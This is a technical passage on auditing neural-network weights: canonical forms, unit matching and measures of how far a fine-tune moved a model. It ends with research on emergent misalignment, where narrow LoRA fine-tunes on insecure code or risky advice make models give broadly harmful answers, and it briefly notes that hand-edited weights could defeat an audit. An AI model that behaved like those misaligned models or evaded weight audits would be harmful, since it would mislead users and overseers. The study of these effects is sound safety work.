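One way to remove coordinate differences between models is to rewrite each model separately in a canonical form, using a fixed rule. The other is alignment, which searches the orbit of the audited model for the version closest to a reference model. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, describe the set of all orbits as a quotient space, in which equivalent models count as a single point. Alignment tries to measure the distance between two of these points. Both methods need a separate technique for each kind of symmetry: scale, order, rotation, and the arbitrary invertible matrices of attention heads and LoRA adapters.

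### Balancing scale

Rescaling a ReLU unit multiplies its incoming weights (including the bias) by a positive factor c and divides its outgoing weights by c. Balancing chooses c so that the two sets of weights have equal norm. If the incoming weights have norm a and the outgoing weights have norm b, then c = √(b/a), and both norms become √(ab). The same c minimizes c²a² + b²/c², the unit's contribution to the squared norm of the weight vector, so the balanced network has the smallest weight norm that rescaling can reach.

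In the two-unit network, the first unit has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 1, and balancing turns both into √2. The second has incoming weight −1 and outgoing weight 3, which become −√3 and √3. The norm of the whole weight vector drops from √15 to √10. If someone has scaled the first unit by 10, its weights are 20 and 0.1, and balancing still gives √2 and √2 because the product of the two weights hasn't changed. After balancing, only the order of the units can differ between equivalent versions, and sorting them by incoming weight removes that difference.

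| Starting weights | After balancing | After sorting by incoming weight |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 1, 3) | (√2, −√3, √2, √3) | (−√3, √2, √3, √2) |
| (−1, 2, 3, 1) | (−√3, √2, √3, √2) | (−√3, √2, √3, √2) |
| (20, −1, 0.1, 3) | (√2, −√3, √2, √3) | (−√3, √2, √3, √2) |

Balancing a deeper network takes several passes, because rescaling one layer changes the incoming norms of the next. A simpler rule scales each unit's incoming weights to length 1 and needs only one pass from input to output. In *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, Erdogan (2025) applied this rule to ReLU networks after reordering their units to match a reference network. For classifiers, Erdogan also normalized the last layer as a whole. That step preserves the highest-scoring class but changes the probabilities, so an audit that compares probabilities should leave it out.

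In a SwiGLU block, the same balancing works between each row of the up projection and the matching column of the down projection. Since negative factors are also allowed, the rule must also fix the sign, for example by making the largest-magnitude entry of each up row positive. For RMSNorm, folding the gains removes the freedom to rescale them.

### Sorting units

To sort the units of a layer, an auditor needs one number per unit that does not depend on the coordinates. The auditor therefore has to normalize the units' scale before sorting them. If two units have incoming weights 2 and 3, multiplying the first weight by 10 reverses their order.

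Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, sort units by their biases, or by a norm of each unit's incoming weights in layers without biases. For attention layers, they use the sum of the absolute values in each row of the first head's value matrix and in each row of the output matrix. These sums are enough if reordering is the only symmetry, which is the case they study. But a change of basis between the value and output matrices alters the sums for the value matrix, so an auditor has to fix the basis before sorting.

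Sorting is fast and needs no reference model, and a detector that takes weights as input can use the sorted weights directly. It works well for testing whether two models are exactly equivalent, but poorly for pairing the units of a base model with those of its fine-tune. Suppose a layer's 8,960 units have norms spread evenly between 1 and 2. Neighboring norms then differ by about 0.0001, and a fine-tune that changes one norm by 0.001 moves that unit past about nine others. Each unit it passes shifts by one place, so subtracting the two sorted matrices compares unrelated units.

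### Matching units to a reference model

Matching avoids this problem by using all of a unit's weights. The auditor computes the similarity of every unit in the reference model to every unit in the audited model, then looks for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. This is a linear assignment problem, and picking the highest similarity first does not always solve it. Suppose unit 1 has similarities 9 and 8 to two candidates, and unit 2 has 8 and 1. Pairing unit 1 with the first candidate leaves unit 2 with the second, for a total of 10, while the other pairing gives 16. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing in time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of units, which is manageable even for thousands of them.

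The original two-unit network is the reference and the swapped version is the suspect. Written as (incoming weight, outgoing weight), the reference's units are (2, 1) and (−1, 3), and the suspect's are (−1, 3) and (2, 1). Keeping the suspect's order gives dot products of 1 and 1, for a total of 2. Swapping its units gives 5 and 10, for a total of 15. The assignment picks the larger total, so it undoes the swap.

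*Model Merging* (2026) describes two ways to compute the similarities between units. Activation matching runs both models on the same data and pairs units that respond alike. Weight matching compares the weights and needs no data. Activation matching can treat each layer separately, because the similarity of two units' outputs does not depend on how the units in other layers are ordered. Weight matching can't, because a unit's incoming weights are listed in the order of the previous layer's units and its outgoing weights in the order of the next layer's.

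### The weight-matching algorithm of Git Re-Basin

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, gave the best-known algorithm for matching all layers by weights. Let M₁, …, M_L be the weight matrices of the reference model and N₁, …, N_L those of the other model, and let P_ℓ reorder the units of hidden layer ℓ. The goal is to make the squared distance between the two models as small as possible. Since reordering doesn't change a model's norm, this is the same as maximizing the dot product of their weights:

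⟨M₁, P₁N₁⟩ + ⟨M₂, P₂N₂P₁ᵀ⟩ + … + ⟨M_L, N_L P_{L−1}ᵀ⟩

Here ⟨X, Y⟩ means multiplying the matrices X and Y entry by entry and adding up the results. Most terms contain two unknown reorderings, so the best order for one layer depends on the order chosen for its neighbors. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the joint problem is NP-hard once a network has two or more hidden layers. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best one. A three-layer network of width 512 has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ combinations, far too many to try them all.

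If all the reorderings except P_ℓ stay fixed, however, what remains is an ordinary linear assignment problem with the similarity table

M_ℓ P_{ℓ−1} N_ℓᵀ + M_{ℓ+1}ᵀ P_{ℓ+1} N_{ℓ+1}

The first part compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights, both under the current order of the neighboring layers. The algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Start with every layer in its given order.
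2. Go through the hidden layers in random order, and for each one compute the table and solve the assignment problem.
3. Repeat until no layer changes.

The process eventually stops because no update can lower the total and there are finitely many orders. In the experiments of Ainsworth and colleagues, it usually stopped within seconds or a few minutes. The result is a local optimum, where reordering any single layer can't raise the total but reordering several together might.

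A small example shows how this can mislead an audit. A network has one input, two hidden layers of two relu units each, and one output. Its first weights are (2, 1), its middle matrix has 3s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and its output weights are (2, 1). Swapping the units in both hidden layers gives an equivalent network with first weights (1, 2), the same middle matrix and output weights (1, 2). The dot product of the two models is 26. Swapping the units back in both layers would raise it to 28, but swapping them in only one layer lowers it to 9, because the middle matrices no longer match. The algorithm therefore stops at once and leaves a functionally identical copy at distance 2 from the original. Activation matching would find both swaps, as would sorting each layer by its incoming weights, starting from the input. Rerunning the algorithm from other starting orders also helps.

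Ainsworth and colleagues wanted to merge models rather than audit them, so they measured success with the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises above the level expected from the two endpoints along a straight line between the models' weights. Independently trained models normally have a high barrier between them. Weight matching reduced it to zero for two ResNets (image classifiers) trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. It did about as well as activation matching and was orders of magnitude faster. A third method, which learns the reorderings by gradient descent on the training loss, did best but required a great deal of computation.

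These results support a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that most solutions found by ordinary training lie in one low-loss region once their units are reordered. However, a barrier remained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect without a barrier. Ordinary training apparently avoids such solutions, but someone editing weights by hand to frustrate an audit might produce them.

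### Rotations and orthogonal Procrustes

To undo a rotation or reflection of the residual stream, an auditor first folds the normalization gains and then needs vectors whose counterparts in the other model are known. Token embeddings are a natural choice, because two models with the same vocabulary list the same tokens in the same order. Let the columns of X be the reference model's embeddings and the columns of Y the audited model's. The task is to find the orthogonal matrix U that makes UY as close as possible to X. It is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and unlike the matching of several layers it has an exact solution:

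1. Compute C = XYᵀ.
2. Take its singular value decomposition, C = EΣFᵀ. The columns of E are perpendicular unit vectors, as are those of F, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of nonnegative numbers called singular values.
3. Replace every singular value with 1, which gives U = EFᵀ.

For example, suppose the reference embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and somebody has rotated them by a quarter turn to (0, 1) and (−2, 0). Then C has rows (0, 1) and (−4, 0), with singular values 4 and 1. Setting both to 1 gives a matrix U with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which rotates the embeddings back to (1, 0) and (0, 2). The solution is unique as long as no singular value of C is zero.

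Without a reference model, an auditor can rotate the stream to the principal axes of the embeddings. The first axis is the direction in which the embeddings vary most, and each later axis is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all earlier ones. The rotation gives a canonical form up to the sign of each axis if no two axes have the same variance.

### Products for attention heads and LoRA adapters

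Changes of basis inside an attention head without rotary position embeddings cancel in the products QᵀK and OV. Theus and colleagues therefore compare these products instead of the four separate matrices, just as an auditor would compare LoRA adapters by the product BA.

To get canonical factors as well, an auditor can take the singular value decomposition of the product and divide each singular value equally between the two sides. For an adapter with BA = EΣFᵀ, the new factors are

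B = EΣ^½, A = Σ^½Fᵀ

with the singular values in decreasing order and any zeros beyond the rank dropped. This is balancing for matrices, since each column of B now has the same norm as the matching row of A. Take a rank-1 adapter with B = (3, 4)ᵀ and A = (1, 0), and an equivalent one with B = (30, 40)ᵀ and A = (0.1, 0). In both cases the product has the single singular value 5, and the canonical factors are √5 · (0.6, 0.8)ᵀ and √5 · (1, 0). For large matrices there is no need to compute the full product, because QR decompositions of B and Aᵀ reduce the work to an r × r matrix, where r is the adapter's rank. Attention biases can go in as an extra column of Q, K or V, because the same change of basis multiplies them.

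If the residual stream has also been rotated by U, then QᵀK becomes UQᵀKUᵀ. The rotation changes the matrix's entries but not its singular values, so the singular values are useful for tracing which model another was derived from.

Rotary embeddings require a different rule for queries and keys because they allow only rotations and scalings within each plane. Replacing Q and K with factors from the singular value decomposition would generally change the attention scores at nonzero offsets. Let Q_j and K_j be the two rows of Q and K that belong to plane j, and let J be a quarter turn. The products Q_jᵀK_j and Q_jᵀJK_j determine the plane's contribution at every offset, and no allowed transformation changes them. To get canonical factors, the auditor can scale Q_j and K_j to equal norms and rotate both by the angle that brings a chosen column of Q_j onto the positive first axis.

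Göbel, Ebelt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Physics*, use another canonical form for matrix products, which they reach through a QR decomposition. Applied to a LoRA adapter, it multiplies A by the inverse of its first r columns, so that those columns become the identity matrix, and changes B to keep the product BA the same. The result is unique whenever the first r columns of A form an invertible matrix, because any further change of basis would alter the identity block. The networks in the paper also contain sine functions with learned frequencies, and Göbel and colleagues put these in canonical form by sorting the frequencies and making them all positive.

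### Aligning whole transformers

Theus and colleagues combined these techniques to align independently trained transformers. Their weight matching repeats three steps. It pairs the heads of each layer by linear assignment, minimizing the squared differences between their QᵀK and OV products. It pairs the hidden units of each MLP, also by linear assignment. It then solves one Procrustes problem for the whole residual stream, using the weights that read from it and write to it. On image models, the barrier stopped falling after five rounds. When they allowed the stream to be reordered but not rotated, further rounds brought no significant improvement.

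They also tested learned matching, which starts from the result of weight matching and adjusts the reorderings and the rotation by gradient descent. Each step mixes the two models' weights in roughly equal parts and lowers the mixture's training loss. They tried both methods on small vision transformers and on two six-layer GPT-2-style language models trained from scratch on a collection of books.

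| Loss barrier after | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Rotations account for the last large drop in every column. The language models still have a barrier of 0.41, which means that perplexity rises by a factor of about 1.5 at the worst point of the path. These models were also far smaller than current ones, so the results are weak evidence about how well independently trained large models can be aligned.

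Learned matching requires training data, which an auditor with only the weights may not have. But weight matching had already found most of the alignment. Learning left the pairings of heads and hidden units essentially unchanged and mainly refined the rotation, by angles mostly under 45 degrees. When learned matching started from the weight matching result, the barrier on the vision models reached zero in one or two epochs (passes through the training data). Without that starting point, a barrier remained even after 15 epochs.

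Theus and colleagues also tried soft permutations, which match one unit with a weighted mixture of several. These often improved the mixed model, although the transformed model no longer computed exactly the same function as before. That change is acceptable when merging models, but it would alter the evidence in an audit.

TransFusion, by Rinaldi and colleagues, is another successor to Git Re-Basin. It reorders attention heads, the coordinates within each head, and hidden units. In *DeepWeightFlow*, Gupta, Biggs and colleagues (2026) aligned sets of 100 independently trained networks with a single reference, using TransFusion for vision transformers and Git Re-Basin for other networks. They then trained a generator to produce new weights. Alignment helped with very large networks but had little benefit for moderately sized ones.

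With more than two models, the pairings may contradict each other. If unit 5 of model A matches unit 8 of model B, and that unit matches unit 2 of model C, a direct comparison of A and C may pair unit 5 of A with a different unit of C. Theus and colleagues cite evidence from Ito and colleagues that weight matching gives more consistent pairings than learned matching. Aligning every model with the same reference gives one consistent set of pairings, but the result depends on the reference.

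### Descendants and independently trained models

Aligning a fine-tuned model with its own base is much easier than aligning two unrelated models. After instruction tuning, the average relative distances in Wang's comparison were at most 0.156. A unit whose weights move by that fraction of their length still has a cosine of at least 0.987 with its old weights, while random directions in a stream with 4,096 coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Trained units are not random, and some move more than the average, but most units of a fine-tuned model should have one clear match in the base. Shuffling the units doesn't change the cosines between matches, so linear assignment can recover the original order.

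Transformers also avoid most of the difficulty of joint matching. Every block reads from the residual stream and writes to it, so the hidden units of one MLP don't connect directly to those of the next. Once the stream's coordinates are fixed, matching each MLP's units is a separate linear assignment problem that can be solved exactly, and so is matching the heads in each layer. For a suspected descendant, the auditor can fold the gains, recover the stream's rotation by applying Procrustes to the token embeddings, and then match each block separately. If nobody has rotated the stream, the recovered rotation should be close to the identity matrix.

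Independently trained models have no original pairing of units to recover. In the experiments of Theus and colleagues, the angles of the rotation found by weight matching were spread almost evenly around the circle, so the two residual streams had essentially unrelated bases. Linear assignment always returns a complete pairing, even for unrelated models, so the auditor should check how good the matches are, for example by comparing each unit's similarity to its partner with its similarity to the next-best candidate. A large gap for nearly all units points to inherited weights, while a small one means that the pairing is only the best of many poor options. A low loss barrier after alignment is weaker evidence of inheritance, since models trained from different random starting points can also have a barrier of zero.

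### Where canonical forms break down

Sorting fails when two units have the same sort key, because their order is then undetermined. Dayan and colleagues call the set of all such cases an exclusion set. For sorting by bias, it contains every network in which two units of the same hidden layer have equal biases. Outside this set, the sorted form is unique and changes continuously with the weights. They also prove that certain networks that take weights as input can approximate any continuous quantity there that does not depend on the order of the units. Inside the exclusion set, this is no longer true, and the same networks can fail to distinguish two models from different orbits.

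The exclusion set has zero volume, so a network whose weights are randomly chosen real numbers almost never falls into it. But stored weights have limited precision. Dayan and colleagues checked 60,000 small networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, each trained to represent one image of a handwritten digit. They rounded the biases to different numbers of bits and counted the networks without ties.

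| Precision of the biases | Networks without ties |
|---|---|
| Full | 100% |
| 16 bits | 97.98% |
| 12 bits | 72.66% |
| 8 bits | 0.62% |

This is the birthday problem, since 32 units form 496 pairs that could coincide and 12 bits allow only 4,096 values. If the biases were spread evenly, about 78% of the networks would have no ties, which is close to the measured share. A layer with 8,960 units has 40 million pairs, so hundreds of ties would be likely even with 16 bits. When Dayan and colleagues accepted any network in which either the biases or one of five norms had no ties, the share accepted at 8 bits rose from 0.62% to about 80%. At 6 bits or fewer, many networks still had ties under every sort key.

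Near-ties cause a different problem, because a tiny change in the weights can reverse the order of two units. A balanced network with incoming weights 1.00 and 1.01 and outgoing weights 1.00 and −1.01 has the sorted form (1.00, 1.01, 1.00, −1.01). If the first unit's weights both grow to 1.02, the two units swap positions and the sorted form becomes (1.01, 1.02, −1.01, 1.02). This change moves the weights by less than 0.03 but the canonical form by about 2.86, more than the length of the whole vector.

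No sorting rule can remove such jumps entirely. If two units are points in a plane and move half a turn around each other, each ends where the other began. Without jumps, the unit listed first would stay first throughout. But the two points occupy the same pair of locations at the end as at the start, so the canonical form must list the same location first, and the other unit is now there. Any rule must therefore jump somewhere along the way, even though the two units never coincide.

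Singular value decompositions can also be ambiguous or unstable. If two singular values are equal, the decomposition doesn't determine their singular vectors, because these can be rotated together without changing the product. If the values are almost equal, a tiny change to the matrix can rotate the vectors by a large angle. For example, the matrix with rows (1.001, 0) and (0, 1) has singular vectors along the axes. The matrix with rows (1, 0.001) and (0.001, 1) differs from it by less than 0.002, but its singular vectors lie at 45 degrees to the axes. Comparing products rather than canonical factors avoids this instability.

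Signs are ambiguous as well, because negating both singular vectors in a pair leaves their product unchanged. A common rule makes the entry with the largest absolute value in one vector positive. Under this rule (0.70, −0.71) becomes (−0.70, 0.71), while (0.71, −0.70) stays as it is, so two nearly equal vectors end up almost opposite. The identity-block form has no sign problem, but it is unstable when the first columns are nearly singular. For a rank-1 adapter with A = (0.001, 5), it gives (1, 5000), and changing the first entry to 0.002 gives (1, 2500).

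Dead units, which have no effect on the output, cause problems for some rules but not others. In the damaged two-unit network (2, −1, 0, 3), the first unit has outgoing weight 0, so the balancing formula gives c = 0, which is not an allowed factor. Applying it anyway sets the unit's incoming weight to 0 without changing the function, and gives the canonical form (−√3, 0, √3, 0). The equivalent network (−5, −1, 0, 3) has the same form, although the two networks still differed after scaling their incoming weights to 1 or −1. Duplicate units are harder to handle. With incoming weights 1 and 1, the outgoing weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) both give 2 relu(x), but the balanced forms differ. Attention heads with equal query-key products cause the same problem. An auditor has to merge such duplicates before using any of these canonical forms to identify the models as equivalent.

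Unstable canonical forms can greatly reduce performance in practice. Göbel and colleagues trained 361 networks to draw samples from a physics model, one network for each combination of two physical parameters, and then trained other models to generate weights for new combinations. They scored the resulting networks by effective sample size, for which 1 is perfect. An autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs weights, scored 0.92 with the original weights and 0.33 with canonical ones. A variational autoencoder fell from 0.91 to 0.40. They explain that the canonical weights varied less smoothly with the physical parameters, and that the data already had a break because the 361 networks came from two separately trained sources. Their own generator, whose internal representation is shaped by the physical parameters as well as the weights, improved from 0.78 to 0.88 with canonical weights.

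## Measuring how much a fine-tune changed

When a fine-tuned model and its base are in the same coordinates, an auditor can subtract one from the other and measure the size of the diff. The four common measures all depend on the coordinates of both files, and none shows how much the model's behavior changed.

### Four measures of a diff

Let W be a base weight matrix and W′ = W + Δ its fine-tuned version, so that Δ is the diff.

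- The relative distance is ‖Δ‖ / ‖W‖, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm.
- The cosine is ⟨W, W′⟩ / (‖W‖ ‖W′‖).
- The share of weights changed is the fraction of entries of Δ that are not zero, or that exceed some tolerance.
- The rank of the diff is the number of linearly independent rows of Δ.

If training leaves the matrix's norm unchanged, the relative distance equals √(2 − 2·cosine). A cosine of 0.999 then means a distance of 0.045, and a cosine of 0.99 means 0.14, so cosines close to 1 can make a sizable diff look negligible. Cosine is also unaffected by a uniform change of scale, so doubling every weight gives a cosine of 1 even though the relative distance is 1.

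The share of weights that a fine-tune changes doesn't determine the rank of the diff. Adding 0.01 to the diagonal of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix changes only 0.1% of its weights but produces a diff of full rank, while adding 0.01 to every entry produces a diff of rank 1. Merging a LoRA adapter also usually produces a low-rank diff that changes nearly every entry of a matrix.

A figure for a whole model also depends on how the auditor combines the tensors. Wang averages over the tensors in each block, so a normalization vector with a few thousand entries counts as much as an MLP matrix with tens of millions. If the auditor instead joins all the weights into one vector before computing the figure, the large matrices have more influence.

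### Coordinates in the diff

Suppose somebody fine-tunes W into W + Δ and then re-expresses the result with an invertible matrix g, such as a reordering of the columns, and makes the compensating change elsewhere. The file now contains (W + Δ)g, and subtracting the base gives

(W + Δ)g − W = Δg + W(g − I)

The term Δg is the fine-tune in new coordinates. The term W(g − I) comes only from the change of coordinates, so it is there even if nobody fine-tuned the model. If a matrix h also changes the output coordinates, the diff becomes hΔg + (hWg − W).

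For example, let W have rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), and let the fine-tune raise the 3 to 3.1. The norm of W is 5, so the relative distance is 0.02. Swapping the columns of the fine-tuned matrix gives rows (0, 3.1) and (4, 0), which raises the relative distance to 1.42 and makes the cosine with W 0. Nearly all of the distance comes from W(g − I), which has rows (−3, 3) and (4, −4) and a norm of 7.07, while Δg still has a norm of 0.1.

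The same thing happens in large matrices when g reorders many columns at random. If the columns are roughly uncorrelated, the norm of W(g − I) is about √2 times that of W, so the relative distance is close to 1.41 however small the fine-tune was. A rescaling also distorts Δg by enlarging the diff in some columns and shrinking it in others.

The other two measures, the number of nonzero entries and the rank, are also unreliable. A rotation turns a diff with few nonzero entries into one with many. A random reordering usually gives a diff of nearly full rank, even if the fine-tune was a rank-1 adapter. Swapping two columns of a copy that was not fine-tuned gives a diff of rank 1, so a low rank does not prove that somebody trained an adapter.

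### Eight models before and after instruction tuning

The table gives Wang's block-by-block results for the eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models mentioned earlier.

| Base model | Cosine of blocks | Mean relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | above 0.999 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | above 0.999 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | above 0.999 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | above 0.999 | 0.045 |
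| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.998 | 0.045 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.998–0.999 | 0.049 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.991–0.995 | 0.110 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.990–0.995 | 0.156 |

Fine-tuning changed almost every tensor, including all 291 in Llama-3.1-8B and 337 of 339 in Qwen2.5-7B, where only two small bias vectors stayed identical. A test for identical tensors would therefore find almost nothing in common between these models and their bases, even though their weights are very close by cosine similarity. Reporting the distances to three decimals overstates their certainty, because an appendix gives different values (0.016 for Mistral and 0.122 for Llama-3.2-1B).

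Instruction tuning can also produce larger values than these. Wang measured three older releases and found 0.052 for Llama-2-7B and 0.140 for Mistral-7B-v0.1, but 0.610 for the first Gemma 2B model. An auditor who treated 0.156 as the maximum would wrongly conclude that something other than instruction tuning had happened to that Gemma model.

Continued pretraining, which trains a base model further on a large new body of text, moved weights much more than most instruction tuning. Wang compared Qwen2.5 base models with four code and math models that Alibaba had made from them by continued pretraining, and the cosines were between 0.52 and 0.75. The cosines are safer to quote than the distances, which are inconsistent. The text gives a range of 0.30 to 0.47, but the table lists 0.831 for the 7-billion-parameter code model. For matrices of equal norm, that model's cosine of 0.637 implies a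 distance of 0.85, which agrees with the table. The other three distances are a little under half of what their cosines imply, so Wang may have computed them with a different formula.

Wang also asked whether models with larger diffs gained more on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Across the eight pairs, the correlation between relative distance and gain was 0.819. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.97, which is too narrow because six of the models come from two families. Instruction tuning is also not meant to improve MMLU scores.

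A more direct test replaced the instruction-tuned model's blocks with the base model's, and relative distance did not predict which of two models this would affect more. Mistral-7B had the smallest relative distance of the eight models, but replacing all 32 of its blocks lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 59.3% to 51.7%. Qwen2.5-7B's relative distance was more than twice as large, but replacing all 28 of its blocks changed none of four test scores by more than two points.

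### Controls that leave the function unchanged

To check that the high cosines reflected inherited weights, Wang applied function-preserving transformations to single blocks. One was the shuffle of MLP units described earlier, which reduced the cosine to 0.002. Another reordered the attention heads. A third rescaled the RMSNorm gains by random factors between 0.5 and 2 and adjusted the query, key and value matrices to compensate.

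| Attention weights of one block | No control | Heads reordered | RMSNorm rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, cosine | 0.9999 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, cosine | 0.9999 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cosine | 0.9994 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, distance | 0.004 | 0.65 | 0.086 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, distance | 0.005 | 0.68 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distance | 0.021 | 0.65 | 0.153 |

The distances here use a symmetric version of the measure. Their values are consistent with dividing by the sum of the two norms, which gives about half the usual relative distance.

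Reordering the heads reduces the cosine almost to zero. Rescaling lowers it only to between 0.94 and 0.97 but multiplies the distance by 7 to 23, so Wang recommends reporting both measures. The cosine after rescaling understates the change because it is an average that includes tensors the rescaling leaves alone. If the columns of a matrix have equal norms, dividing them by random factors from the range used for rescaling gives a cosine of 0.924 with the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rescaling affects three of the four attention matrices, and (3 × 0.924 + 1) / 4 is 0.943, the value Wang measured. The Qwen models also have three bias vectors that the rescaling doesn't affect, so the average over seven tensors is 0.967, which also matches Wang's measurement.

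### Why ordinary fine-tuning keeps the base's coordinates

Fine-tuning could in principle move a model along its orbit as well as away from it, but the gradient has no component along the orbit. Every point on an orbit gives the same outputs and therefore the same training loss, so the slope of the loss is zero in any direction along the orbit.

The first unit of the two-unit network, for example, has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 1. For positive x, its output is the product of the two weights times x, so the gradient is proportional to (1, 2), with the incoming weight listed first. Rescaling the unit slightly moves the weights in the direction (2, −1), whose dot product with (1, 2) is 0.

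This has a consequence for gradient flow, the idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Certain quantities keep their starting values throughout training. Zhao and colleagues survey these conserved quantities, which correspond to continuous symmetries such as scaling. For a relu unit, the conserved quantity is

‖incoming weights‖² − ‖outgoing weights‖²

In the example, the conserved quantity is 4 − 1 = 3 for the first unit and 1 − 9 = −8 for the second. Rescaling the first unit by 10 changes its value to 399.99, which gradient flow could not have done. For the query and key matrices of a head without rotary embeddings, the matrix QQᵀ − KKᵀ is conserved. With rotary embeddings, only ‖Q_j‖² − ‖K_j‖² is conserved for each plane j, where Q_j and K_j are the pairs of rows of Q and K that belong to that plane. For a LoRA adapter, BᵀB − AAᵀ is conserved.

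Rotations do not give a conserved quantity of this kind. The gradient still has no component along a rotation, but many small perpendicular movements can add up to a slight net rotation, an effect that is second-order for a small diff. Reorderings are discrete, so to exchange two hidden units, training would have to move each unit's weights all the way to the other's values, and nothing about a short fine-tune would cause that.

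Real training departs from gradient flow in three ways. First, the steps are finite, so even plain gradient descent changes the conserved quantities a little. In the example, a step that lowers the weights by 0.01 and 0.02 changes the quantity from 3 to 2.9997.

Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step. This also shrinks the difference between incoming and outgoing norms, which slowly balances the units. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies the conserved quantity by (1 − ηλ)². A fine-tune of 1,000 steps with η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1 reduces it by only 0.2% in total. A pretraining run of 100,000 steps with η = 0.0003 and the same λ would remove more than 99% of it. Weight decay does not rotate the weights, because all rotated versions have the same norm.

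Adam has a larger effect than gradient descent because it largely cancels the scale of the gradients. Its first step in the example lowers both weights by about the same amount. The direction (1, 1) is not perpendicular to (2, −1), and a step of 0.01 takes the conserved quantity from 3 to 2.98, a change 67 times as large as under gradient descent. A fine-tune with Adam therefore drifts along the orbit, so part of the diff may be a change of coordinates even when no one introduced one deliberately. But the drift cannot be longer than the path the weights travel, and Adam moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. The cosines above 0.99 in Wang's comparison confirm that instruction-tuned models usually stay close to the coordinates of their base.

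### Why a small diff can have a large effect

A single formula covers both errors. For a small diff, now written as one long vector δ of changes to all the weights, the change in the model's output probabilities is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are the same. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to a change in each direction of weight space. In directions along the orbit, F is zero, so the outputs stay the same. In other directions, it can be very large or very small. A diff of length 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.5 in a direction where F is 100, and 0.00005 in a direction where F is 0.01.

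*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to bound the size of an update. If one training step changes the outputs by a divergence of at most K, and F is at least μ in the directions of the step, then the update's length is at most about √(2K/μ). With K = 0.001 and μ = 10, the limit is about 0.014. To infer from a small change in weights that the outputs barely changed, an auditor would need an upper limit on F, which this bound does not provide.

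### Low-rank updates and broad misbehavior

Research on emergent misalignment shows that small updates can have broad effects. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow harmful task starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They asked eight questions unrelated to code, collected 800 responses per model, and had another language model judge them. The share of responses that were both coherent and misaligned fell as the rank of the LoRA adapters increased.

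| Adapter rank | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

These figures come from one training run per rank. In a separate comparison of four runs per method, rank-32 adapters gave 3.4% and full fine-tuning on the same data gave 0.3%. The lowest-rank diff had the broadest effect. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn the narrow task on its own, so training relies on the base model's existing general tendency toward misbehavior.

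To test whether the size of the diff explained the result, they also added a penalty on the squared distance from the base during full fine-tuning. Misaligned responses stayed between 0.1% and 1.1% at every penalty strength, even though the strongest penalty also removed the insecure coding. Forcing the diff to be smaller did not reproduce the adapters' effect.

A low-rank diff is not a warning sign in itself. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low rates of misaligned responses at every rank. The 32-billion-parameter model, when trained on bad medical advice, gave misaligned responses 21–22% of the time after full fine-tuning and 25–29% after LoRA. Misalignment depends on the model, the data and the training method together, and the rank of the diff reveals only the training method.

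Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 adapter trained on risky financial advice. When they then trained the model on safe advice, misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 examples and did not return when they retrained on the risky data. This apparent recovery depended on the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. With answers of similar length, the model could become misaligned again. A rank-1 update can therefore cause broad misbehavior, but how long the misbehavior lasts depends on details of the data that have little to do with harm. They also found that abrupt turns in the adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently match changes in behavior.

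Useful abilities can also come from tiny updates. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their method, TinyLoRA, keeps the main singular directions of each weight matrix fixed and recombines them using a weighted sum of fixed random matrices. The trained numbers are the coefficients of that sum, and all the adapted matrices can share the same 13. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, reached only 83% with the same number of parameters.

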